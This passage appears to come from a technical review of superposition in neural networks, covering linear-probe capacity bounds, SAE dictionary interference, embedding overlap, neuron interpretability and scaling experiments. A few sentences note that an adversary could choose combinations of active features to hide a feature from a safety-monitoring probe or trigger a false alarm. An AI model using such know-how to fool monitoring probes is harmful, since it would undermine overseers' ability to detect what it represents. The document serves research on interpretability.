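Garg and colleagues also proved that the k² growth is almost unavoidable. For a fixed ε, any linear readout needs a width at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided m is large enough compared with k. They consider the table of products vᵢ·wⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to read its own feature correctly. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its absolute value is above ε/k. If a probe's row had 2k large entries, at least k of them would have the same sign. Switching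 on k features with same-sign entries would push the probe's reading more than ε away from 0 even though its own feature is absent. Every row in a successful layout must therefore have fewer than 2k large entries.

The remaining step is to show that a narrow layer always produces a forbidden row. The table has rank at most d, and Alon's theorem implies that a low-rank table with large diagonal entries must also have a large entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, so each group contains at least one interfering pair. They then draw a graph that links the two features in each interfering pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of links in a graph where every group of a given size contains a link. Here that minimum is high enough that some probe must have 2k large entries, which makes its row forbidden.

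Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove the k² term. If a probe followed by an increasing function separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the probe's raw readings must already be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a threshold on those readings would work equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound applies to such thresholds. The ReLU helped in the toy network because that network minimised average error and could fail on rare combinations, while this theorem requires success on every combination.

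### Active sets that nobody chose to cause trouble

The worst case occurs only when k active features all have unusually large overlaps of the same sign with one probe. Most combinations are far less harmful because positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how much this helps when the set of active features is fixed in advance and the directions are random and independent of that set.

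Each overlap has an average square of 1/d. The sum of k independent overlaps therefore has a typical size of √(k/d), whereas k overlaps of that size with the same sign would add up to k/√d. Vompa shows that the error in one reading exceeds ε with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this probability over all m features gives a sufficient width. If there is no other noise, all the readings are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

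d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, in layers with 64 to 512 dimensions. A slightly sharper version of the formula predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, find the point at which such readouts begin to fail when both the directions and the active set are random. They consider features with the values 0 and 1 and a single threshold for all of them. The readout works as long as the weakest reading of a present feature stays above the strongest reading of an absent one. As k and m/k grow, the width at which this changes approaches

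d = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

Li and colleagues also show that interference can grow in proportion to k if an adversary sees the directions before picking the active features. A network that must detect pairs of features needs width of order k log m for random sets, but order k² log m if it must work for every set, at least when m is vastly larger than k.

Real inputs probably fall between these cases. The features in a passage of text are related, and training adjusts their directions to the combinations that occur. Training might separate features that often appear together, which would reduce interference below the random level, or give them similar directions, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues. Vompa acknowledges that the link between these theorems and language models is speculative. The worst case still matters for safety monitoring,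 because someone trying to hide a feature from a probe or trigger a false alarm can search for the harmful combinations.

### Recovering features with a nonlinear decoder

A linear probe reads each feature separately, so it can't distinguish a weak signal of its own feature from interference by features that overlap with it. A decoder that estimates all the features together can. Basis pursuit, for example, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations, which tends to select lists with few active features. With suitable directions, including random ones, it exactly recovers every list with at most k active features at a width of order k log(m/k). Compressed sensing, the study of such methods, is older than research on superposition.

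A rough count suggests why k log(m/k) is a natural limit. There are at least (m/k)ᵏ ways to choose k active features out of m, so recording which ones are active takes at least k log₂(m/k) bits. If each dimension can hold only a fixed number of distinguishable values, the width must grow at least in proportion to this number of bits.

The difference between k² and k means that a layer could hold many more simultaneous features than linear probes can reliably read. Vompa argues that ordinary SAEs share this limitation because their encoders apply one linear map and then keep the largest results. Other researchers have shown that transformers can carry out the repeated corrections that a nonlinear decoder needs, though this does not establish that trained models do so.

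Vompa tested whether better decoding helps SAEs on real activations. In a layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with a standard SAE's output raised the model's loss by 0.100. An SAE based on matching pursuit, which selects one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before selecting the next, raised it by 0.041. But Vompa's method, which corrects all the selected features together, raised it by 0.132 after 16 rounds, more than the standard SAE. In the image model CLIP, both methods did better than the standard SAE. These results show that a more powerful decoder can preserve more of what a model uses, but not whether the recovered features are easier to describe or edit.

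### A layer with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose that a layer has 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features, or sixteen per dimension. The Welch bound is

√(61,440 / (4,096 × 65,535)) ≈ 0.015

Random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so an average pair is close to the minimum. But among more than two billion pairs, the largest overlap is likely to be about 0.10.

With a permitted error of 0.5, the rule μ < ε/k then guarantees correct readings for only about four active features. This count is sensitive to rounding, since the coin-toss argument limits the largest overlap to 0.104, which allows four, while a typical random layout would have a largest overlap of 0.097, which just allows five. If a layout with 65,536 directions reached the Welch bound, the same rule would guarantee correct readings for 33 active features.

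If twenty features are active, each with the value 1, the rule allows an error of up to 2, but the typical error is √(20/4,096), or about 0.07. The largest error among all 65,536 readings would usually be about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 would identify every feature correctly. An adversary who chose the twenty features that overlap most with an absent feature's probe could make that feature read about 1.2. Nine features chosen this way would usually be enough to push the reading past 0.5.

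Vompa's formula guarantees all the readings with 99% probability for up to 31 active features, provided the set was fixed in advance. The actual limit for random sets is higher, just below 100 according to a version of the formula by Li and colleagues adjusted for finite sizes. At that limit, the strongest reading among the absent features and the weakest among the present ones are both about 0.64, so no threshold reliably separates present features from absent ones.

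These readings are accurate even though linear readouts explain on average only a sixteenth of each feature's variance here, because of the limit on capacity shares. Each feature is present on about one input in 3,300, so small errors on all the other inputs add up to more than its variance until a threshold removes them.

The same formulas can be turned around to find the width that 65,536 features need if twenty of them are active:

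| Requirement | Approximate width |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions, no error | 65,536 |
| Random directions, linear readout, error below 0.5 on every active set | 71,000 |
| Random directions, linear readout, error below 0.5 on a set fixed in advance, with 99% probability | 2,600 |
| Random directions, basis pursuit, typical active set without noise | 320 |

The last figure comes from the approximation 2k ln(m/k), which Li and colleagues quote for nonnegative values. The second row is larger than the first, so a designer who insisted on this kind of guarantee for every combination would do better to make the features orthogonal. Superposition saves a lot of width only if the designer accepts failures on rare combinations or uses a decoder more powerful than a linear probe.

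### Readable features can have similar directions

A limit on coherence is stricter than linear readout requires. Because interference comes from the products vᵢ·wⱼ, each direction needs to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes, not to their directions. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example from nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, …, cₘ and two further vectors a and b. In one version of it, the directions and probes are

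wᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and vᵢ = cᵢ + 3b

Any two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because most of their length comes from the shared vector a. If a and b are orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ, which takes two dimensions, then vᵢ·wⱼ equals cᵢ·cⱼ, so the shared parts add no interference to the readings. Someone who measured only the overlap between directions would wrongly conclude that the features were unreadable.

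The probes in this example are about three times as long as usual, so they amplify noise in the activations by the same factor. Garg and colleagues show that the strange geometry depends on this extra length. If all directions and probes have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each feature's probe must point almost the same way as its direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions.

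Similar directions also make editing more error-prone. Suppose only feature 1 is active and someone tries to remove feature 2 by deleting everything along w₂. This also deletes most of the shared part of w₁, and the probe for feature 2 then reads about −0.9 instead of 0. A safe edit requires knowing the probe as well as the direction, because the editor must read feature 2 with its probe and subtract that multiple of w₂, which is zero here.

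Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that the Welch bound still holds with separate probes. It applies to the products vᵢ·wⱼ whenever each probe returns 1 for its own feature, because the table of products again has low rank and ones along its diagonal. Shrinking the probes reduces the interference but also reduces the signal by the same factor. Borobia and colleagues also found that random directions, read with the best linear probes, have a mean squared interference within 0.05% of the minimum. Coming close to the minimum is therefore no evidence that training arranged a dictionary's directions well. The released SAE dictionaries they measured all had more interference than random ones.

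### Computing takes more width than storing

A network has to derive new features from those a layer stores, such as the AND of two features, which is 1 only when both are present. It can detect an AND by adding the readings of the two features and testing whether the sum exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2. Li and colleagues found that this takes more width than reading single features, because the sum includes interference from both readings. With m = k⁴, reading every feature takes a width of about 18k ln k, and detecting every AND directly takes about 50k ln k. For the layer with 4,096 dimensions, their finite-size formula puts the limit near 40 active features for ANDs, compared with almost 100 for single features.

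That calculation gives every AND its own output unit, but in a real network the results must fit into the next layer. Twenty active features form 190 active pairs, so storing all their ANDs would greatly increase k. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study networks whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. They prove that computing m′ new features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, although storing them can take only on the order of log m′.

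The lower bound comes from counting weight settings. A network design that can compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs needs a different setting of its weights for each list. The same ANDs can be ordered in m′! ways, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is of order m′ log m′. A layer of d neurons that feeds into another of the same size has d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, d² must be at least of order m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit show that the same bound holds when the network is allowed errors on a fixed fraction, below half, of the relevant inputs.

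They also constructed networks that nearly reach the bound. In the simplest part of the construction, each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and both of its inputs add 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 followed by a ReLU leaves a neuron active only if both inputs are present. The sets overlap, so stray activity appears in other sets, but averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes it. The main construction allows only two active inputs. Extending it to k active inputs multiplies the width by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m, and k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million when k is 20.

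By this count, a layer with d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, compared with d features if each has its own dimension. Sharing dimensions therefore multiplies the number of features by at most on the order of d/log d, which is a few hundred for 4,096 neurons, ignoring unknown constants. This is still a large advantage over orthogonality, but far smaller than the exponential advantage for storage.

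The limit applies to designs that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A single regular task can need less. Shi and colleagues cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes all the pairwise ANDs of m features readable using about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of active features is fixed. This is well below the bound for arbitrary lists of equally many pairs, because a network that always computes every pair does not have to store which pairs to compute.

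## How much overlap trained language models contain

The argument against forced orthogonality assumes that trained models store more features than their layers have dimensions, with overlaps small enough to filter out. Nobody can check this directly, because no one has a complete list of a model's features. Researchers have instead measured the overlap between vectors they can list, such as a model's word vectors, the directions in SAE dictionaries and the outputs of single neurons.

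### Overlap between token embeddings

A language model first replaces each token with a learned vector of d numbers, called its embedding. Later layers add more vectors to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A typical vocabulary has 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, far more than d, so the embeddings can't all be orthogonal. Guha (2026) measured how far 45 open models depart from orthogonality in *Representational Capacity*.

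For each model, Guha computed the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings. In many models, most pairs had a similarity close to zero. A longer tail on the positive side contained variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and to a lesser extent words with related meanings. To separate this tail from incidental overlap, Guha set a threshold at the mean similarity plus two standard deviations. Guha treats this threshold as the model's tolerance for overlap, but acknowledges that it is a heuristic with no formal justification.

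The models fall into two groups, with a tolerance below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14, which are mostly narrower. Nearly all of the 14 have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score candidates for the next token. In models with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, which suggests that different layouts suit the two tasks. Tying does not fully explain the split, since the larger Gemma models have tied embeddings but low tolerances, and some untied models have high ones.

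The high-overlap models' embeddings typically have an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.9. This does not rule out superposition, although Guha concludes that it does. If every embedding contains the same constant vector, all pairs look similar, but the constant carries no information and a later layer can subtract it. The directions in Garg and colleagues' construction also shared a large vector, yet linear probes could read every feature.

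For the low-overlap class, Guha estimates capacity, the number of directions that could fit if no pair exceeded the tolerance ε. Guha used an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible and fitted a formula to the results:

m ≤ d · exp(dε²/1.293)

Capacity rises very steeply with ε. At a width of 8,192, a more elaborate version of the formula gives almost a million times as many directions at a tolerance of 0.09 as at 0.05. Slightly more overlap could give wider models enormous capacity, but Guha found that they tend to have lower tolerances. They may need readings with less interference, or they may already have all the directions they can use. Guha also says the trend may come from some other difference between large and small models.

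The absolute capacities are unreliable because both formulas extrapolate far beyond the 32,000 vectors used to fit them. For Llama 2 7B, the elaborate formula gives 40 million directions and the simple one gives about two billion. Width and tolerance are also only weakly correlated across the 31 models (about −0.2), and the correlation nearly disappears without the widest model, Llama 3.1 405B.

Random directions make a useful comparison, because their typical overlap of 1/√d also shrinks as d grows. Guha's estimator would give 2/√d for them.

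| Model | Width | Guha's tolerance | Same estimate for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B A3B | 2,048 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

All 31 models have 1.4 to 4.5 times as much overlap as random directions would, and this ratio tends to be higher in wider models. The finding that directions are closer to orthogonal in large models therefore holds only for the raw overlap figures.

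The same comparison counts against Guha's claim that training packs embeddings more tightly than chance. Guha calculates that only about 277 random directions would fit within Llama 2 7B's tolerance of 0.0645, although the model has 32,000 tokens. But that limit applies only when no pair exceeds 0.0645, and many pairs of the model's embeddings do, since the threshold is only two standard deviations above the mean. Guha's estimator gives 0.031 for 32,000 random directions, about half the model's value.

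Guha extends the tolerance from embeddings to features, reasoning that both occupy the same space and that later layers read both with inner products. Guha calls this a hypothesis and proposes testing it on activations from the middle of a model. It may not hold, because each position in a text holds exactly one token, so k is 1 at the input and interference from several embeddings never adds up. A model could tolerate overlaps there that would cause serious errors in a later layer with twenty active features.

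### Cross-talk in SAE dictionaries

SAE dictionaries come closer to the features of the middle layers. Borobia and colleagues measured how much interference remains in 40 matrices of directions from trained models when each direction gets the best possible linear probe. They divided the mean squared interference by the smallest value possible for a matrix of the same shape, which is the square of the Welch bound, so the minimum score is 1.

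Of the 40 matrices Borobia and colleagues analyze, 24 are SAE decoders, the D in the earlier formula. Their abstract states this correctly, but their introduction describes all 40 as SAE decoders. The other 16 come from inside a language model called LFM2.5-350M. Like most language models, it contains MLP blocks, each of which computes the activations of a large set of neurons from the residual stream. Each neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. The 16 matrices, called down-projections, hold these fixed vectors, so they show what the model's neurons add to the stream rather than directions inferred by an SAE.

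| Directions | Interference relative to the minimum | Dispersion of leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |
| The 40 matrices from trained models | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |

The last column is based on leverage, which measures how distinct a direction is from the others. Leverage is 1 for a direction orthogonal to all the others and falls towards 0 for one in a crowded region. It resembles the capacity share from the toy network, but assumes the best linear probe instead of one along the feature's own direction. If the directions in a matrix span the layer, their leverages add up to d, so one can rise only if others fall. Dispersion is the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean.

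Uneven leverage raises the average interference because interference increases more for crowded directions than it decreases for isolated ones. A direction with leverage h receives a total squared interference of 1/h − 1. With sixteen directions per dimension, the average leverage is 1/16, or 0.0625, and if all directions have equal leverage, each receives 15. If half have a leverage of 0.075 and the other half 0.05, the totals are 12.3 and 19, which average 15.7, and the matrix scores 1.04. Borobia and colleagues proved that uneven leverage accounts for the entire excess over the minimum.

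The excess is small on average. The highest score, 1.2018, belongs to a dictionary for the middle of Qwen3-8B, which has the same shape as the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 features in the previous section. In that dictionary, the excess raises the typical interference between a pair of features from about 0.0151 to 0.0166. The effect is larger for the worst-placed directions. In all 40 matrices, by the time 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix, there is at least one feature that no linear probe with a threshold can identify correctly in every combination. For random matrices of the same shapes, this failure is guaranteed only with 4 to 40 more active features.

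The unevenness seems to come from what the model learned rather than from SAE training alone, though the evidence is limited to one pair of models. Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had trained with the same recipe, one on the language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model had more excess interference at all ten layers.

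These results don't establish how many features a model has. Whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of directions, and that choice hardly affects the score. For one layer of Pythia-160m, the score was 1.067 with about five directions per dimension and 1.073 with 85. Borobia and colleagues also point out that a matrix made of several copies of one orthogonal basis would score exactly 1. A model could therefore look almost perfectly packed when it had only d orthogonal features and the SAE had duplicated each one.

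### Overlap that carries meaning

Related concepts may overlap because they are related, even in a layer with plenty of room. In the packing argument, by contrast, overlap is a drawback that results from a lack of room. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested whether overlap reflects relatedness by comparing it with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly.

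Researchers built a vector for each word by averaging a model's activations over four prompts about it. For each of 32 scales, they built an axis by averaging the differences between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites. The main experiments used a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B and an earlier layer of Llama 3.2 3B. On every scale, words' positions along the axis correlated with people's ratings, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. When two axes had a high cosine similarity, people's ratings on the corresponding scales tended to be correlated.

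A shortage of dimensions can't explain these overlaps by itself. The layers have 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions, far more than the 32 needed to make all 32 axes orthogonal. If the axes were orthogonal, each component would account for about 3% of their total variance, and the top three for about 9%. The top three actually accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one.

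The overlaps also affected steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline added one axis to the activations at a word, scaled to a third of the activations' length, then asked the model to place the word on a different scale. The side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two axes, so steering "piano" towards "beautiful" would also tend to make the model call it soft. Both the side effects and the intended effects were much weaker in the 70B model, so the larger model had probably not separated the concepts any better. These side effects are a problem for someone who wants to change a single property, but they follow associations that people share, which makes them more predictable than random interference.

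The axes might overlap and still be made of orthogonal features. Suppose "beautiful" combines a feature for general goodness with one for appearance, and "kind" combines the same goodness feature with one for behaviour. If the three features are orthogonal and equally strong, the two concepts have a cosine similarity of 1/2. Forcing the three features to be orthogonal would preserve this overlap, but forcing "beautiful" and "kind" to be orthogonal would remove it.

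Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued in *Distributed Representations* that shared representation makes generalisation automatic. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too, and a network that represents the two animals with similar patterns makes the same inference. For a linear readout v, a training step on an example with activations w₁ adds ηw₁ to v, where η is a scalar. This changes the reading for a second concept, with activations w₂, by η(w₁·w₂). The change is zero if the two directions are orthogonal, and half the change for the first concept if they have length one and an inner product of 0.5. The same inner product therefore produces both interference and generalisation, and whether it helps depends on whether the two concepts should be treated alike.

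Overlap can also help a network store correlated features, such as "December" and "Christmas" in the earlier example. Suppose that two features, each with variance s, have correlation ρ, and the layer has one dimension for both. If the layer stores only feature 1 and uses it to predict feature 2, the total expected squared error is s(1 − ρ²). If it gives both features the same direction and stores their sum, the best linear readout has a total error of s(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 these errors are 0.36s and 0.20s, so complete overlap gives the lower error, even without sparsity or a ReLU. However, the stored sum is harder to interpret because it does not show which feature was present.

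Prieto and colleagues found that layouts with helpful overlap were more common when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These layouts also produced clusters of related words and circular arrangements, both of which researchers had seen in real language models but could not explain as packing. Elhage and colleagues had already found in 2022 that correlated features in toy networks sometimes merge into one. They also found that features that tend not to occur together are more likely to share a subspace. This follows from the packing argument, because such features seldom interfere.

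Forced orthogonality can remove useful information along with noise, but only when a layer is short of room or when the model has seen too few examples of one concept and needs to use what it learned about another. In a layer with room for every feature, orthogonal directions lose nothing, because later layers can read "December" and "Christmas" separately and learn how they are related. A penalty on overlap, such as the one in the SAE variant OrtSAE, depends only on the angle between directions, so it reduces helpful and harmful overlap alike. Borobia and colleagues found crowded directions in trained models that might be clusters of related features, but their study did not test this.

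### Neurons with one main job

Polysemantic neurons were much of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread that evidence. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Its preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The exact shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

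These percentages describe how features align with neurons, so they do not determine how many features a layer holds. Counting poles separately is also compatible with superposition, because a neuron whose two poles have different functions stores two features in opposite directions, like the antipodal pairs in the toy network.

Cammarata found more direct evidence about the number of features by training versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, with improvements to its architecture. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as a single car neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones. Larger versions divided these broad concepts into narrower ones, such as specific cars. If language models behave the same way, a model without enough room for all its features loses fine distinctions instead of packing unrelated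 features together, and forced orthogonality would do less harm than the toy network suggests. But this evidence comes from looking at neurons one at a time, which could miss a feature spread thinly over many of them.

A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the Gospel writer John and to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. It adds the name "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Again, this measures alignment, not the number of features in a layer or the angles between them.

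Work on neurons suggests that researchers may be able to read and steer a model without first making its features orthogonal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering models with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a keyword search. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had earlier found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

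Two further measurements concern k, the number of features active at once, if each neuron counts as a feature. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. But the remaining 7.8% amounts to 320 neurons per layer for each token, many more than the twenty active features in the previous section's example. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep within the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore use a smaller share of their features at once and still have more of them interfering.

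Clean neurons may even support the premise that features outnumber dimensions. An MLP block usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and the ratio is 4.5 to 1 in the LFM2.5-350M blocks that Borobia and colleagues measured. If every neuron in such a block wrote a different concept, the stream would have to carry 4.5 concepts per dimension from that block alone, so their directions would have to overlap. The block's activations could still be free of superposition, with one concept for each neuron. The number of concepts would be lower if many neurons write the same one, as the two halves of a duplicated basis would. Neither Cammarata nor Shone and Dunlap report how many distinct concepts their neurons represent.

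## Whether sharing dimensions improves a model's performance

To find out whether a model benefits from overlap between its representations of concepts, researchers have to change the amount of overlap and compare loss or accuracy. Measuring the overlap in a finished model cannot show this. The result depends on what the researchers hold fixed, because a network can also reduce interference by using more dimensions, parameters or computation.

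### More overlap at the same width

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) varies the amount of superposition while keeping the model's width fixed. It uses the toy network from Elhage and colleagues but makes some features more common than others. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and an active feature takes a value between 0 and 2. By default, an average of one feature is active per input.

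Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control how many features the network represented, counting a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. Positive decay penalizes length, so a feature direction stays long only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the penalty. Under positive decay, the network represented about d features and ignored the rest. Negative decay pulls every feature direction towards length one, and the network then represented all the features.

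When the network represents only d features, nearly all of its loss comes from the ones it ignores. If it reproduces the d most common features perfectly and outputs zero for the others, its expected squared error is

(4/3)(p₍d₊₁₎ + … + pₘ)

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's value. Suppose there are 1,000 features and pᵢ is proportional to 1/i. The error is then about 0.53 with 50 dimensions and 0.41 with 100. Doubling the width removes less than a quarter of the error, because the many rare features left out still add up.

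When a network represents every feature, its loss comes mostly from interference. In a network of width d, well-spread directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/d, in line with the Welch bound, so doubling the width should halve the loss. Liu and colleagues confirmed this with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. For three patterns of feature frequency, the loss scaled as d^−1.01, d^−1.0 and d^−0.89. At any width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

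Sharing dimensions still helps when a few features are much more common than the rest. Suppose the probability pᵢ of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^α, with α above 1. With an orthogonal layout, the loss then falls as d^(−(α − 1)), where d is the number of dimensions. If features can overlap, about d²/2 of them can keep their overlaps small, so only much rarer features are represented poorly. The exponent doubles to −2(α − 1) once α exceeds 1.5. At α = 1.75, it is −1.5 instead of −0.75. Liu and colleagues observed this rule in their experiments and explained it informally, but did not prove it.

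Raising the average number of active features to about 7.5 increased the loss roughly in proportion, but the loss still fell with width at the same rate.

These experiments support the argument against forced orthogonality, at least for a network that only has to store and return independent features. But weight decay is an imperfect way to compare the two layouts. At high settings it suppresses even features that would fit without overlap, which makes the orthogonal layout look worse than it needs to. Its effect also depends on the data; when Prieto and colleagues used correlated features, it encouraged helpful overlap.

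### The fit to language models

The loss of language models also falls as a power of their size, a pattern called a neural scaling law. Liu and colleagues propose superposition as one of its causes. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the output head, the matrix that scores possible next tokens. Every token's vector had nonzero length, and tokens far outnumber dimensions, so they concluded that these models are in strong superposition.

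They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

loss = C/dᵃ + a constant for each combination of model family and text collection

The fit has 18 adjustable numbers, including the 16 constants. It gives a = 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width cuts the part of the loss that depends on model size by about 47%. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, imply a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

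Both exponents are close to the toy network's value of 1, but this does not establish that superposition is the cause. Nobody varied the amount of superposition in these language models, so there is no weakly superposed model to compare them with. Other properties also changed with width. Wider models tended to have more layers, and the number of parameters grew roughly as d to the power 2.5, so a model twice as wide had nearly six times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues accept that depth affects the loss, so to explain an overall exponent near 1, they have to suppose that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate to the loss due to limited width.

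Their measurements of overlap don't settle whether sharing dimensions improves performance, because the average squared overlap in the output heads fell roughly as 1/d, as it would for random directions. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output head and leaves out the middle layers, where most of the computation happens. They also found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation or lets a model learn from fewer examples. There is some evidence that it speeds up training, but only from an artificial set-up in which one network is trained to match another's outputs.

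Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. They point to nGPT, an architecture that keeps its weight vectors at length one, much as negative weight decay does, and that trains faster than usual. But nGPT also fixes the length of the activations, so its faster training can't be attributed to superposition alone.

### Sharing neurons to compute new features

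There is weaker evidence that sharing dimensions helps a network compute new features, rather than only store and return old ones. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues found that the trained network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

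Bhagat and colleagues later traced this advantage to a flaw in the task. The original setup passed the features through a fixed random matrix, which mixed a little of each feature into the target outputs of the others. The network had lowered its loss by fitting this mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained networks on the corrected task with different loss functions. Under squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest, just as a design with one neuron per feature would. Raising the errors to a higher power penalizes a large error on any one feature more heavily, and under those losses the network spread its errors across all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. So whether a network shares neurons can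 depend on how heavily its loss penalizes large errors relative to small ones.

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks, up to 400 dimensions wide, and found that the loss function also affects how easily a linear probe can read the features. With squared error, interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, even with the best linear probes. With fourth-power error, it was within 0.02% of the minimum. This gap would arise if the networks trained with squared error dropped some features, since no probe can read a discarded feature. Changing the loss function can therefore make readout much more accurate at a fixed width, without forcing features to be orthogonal.

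### The same parameters in more neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, reduced interference by adding neurons without adding nonzero weights. They split each neuron in a trained network into two or four smaller ones, each of which kept a different share of the original neuron's inputs. Copying the neuron's outputs created extra weights, so they deleted the smallest weights until the network had as many as before. They then trained the split network and the original for the same length of time.

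In one test, the network had to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs had all four switched on. Each group counts as one feature. The original network had eight neurons, and the split networks had sixteen.

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split so that each group stays together | 16 | 99.4% |

Splitting neurons helps because it makes collisions between groups rarer. Two groups collide when one neuron receives all the inputs of both. If each neuron is split α ways at random and each group has k inputs, the chance that all 2k inputs land in the same piece of a given neuron is about α to the power −(2k − 1). With α = 2 and k = 4, collisions become about 128 times rarer. But a neuron can detect a group only if it receives all four of the group's inputs, and a random split keeps them together in about one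 neuron in eight. With eight neurons, that leaves about one intact detector for each group, which probably explains why random splitting did worse than splitting by group.

Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. The gains were largest when the original network had few neurons for the task, sometimes doubling accuracy. They shrank as the original network grew wider, unless the number of image classes grew too. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, a 32-neuron classifier split four ways was as accurate as an unsplit one with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Adding neurons was not enough by itself, since networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when the pieces of a neuron could share inputs.

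These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. At a fixed width, reducing overlap means giving up features, but Kong and colleagues fixed the number of nonzero weights and let the width grow. Interference then fell and accuracy rose. Counting only nonzero weights understates the resources their method needs, because the network must compute and store more activations, and ordinary hardware processes scattered weights slowly. They have not tested the method on transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

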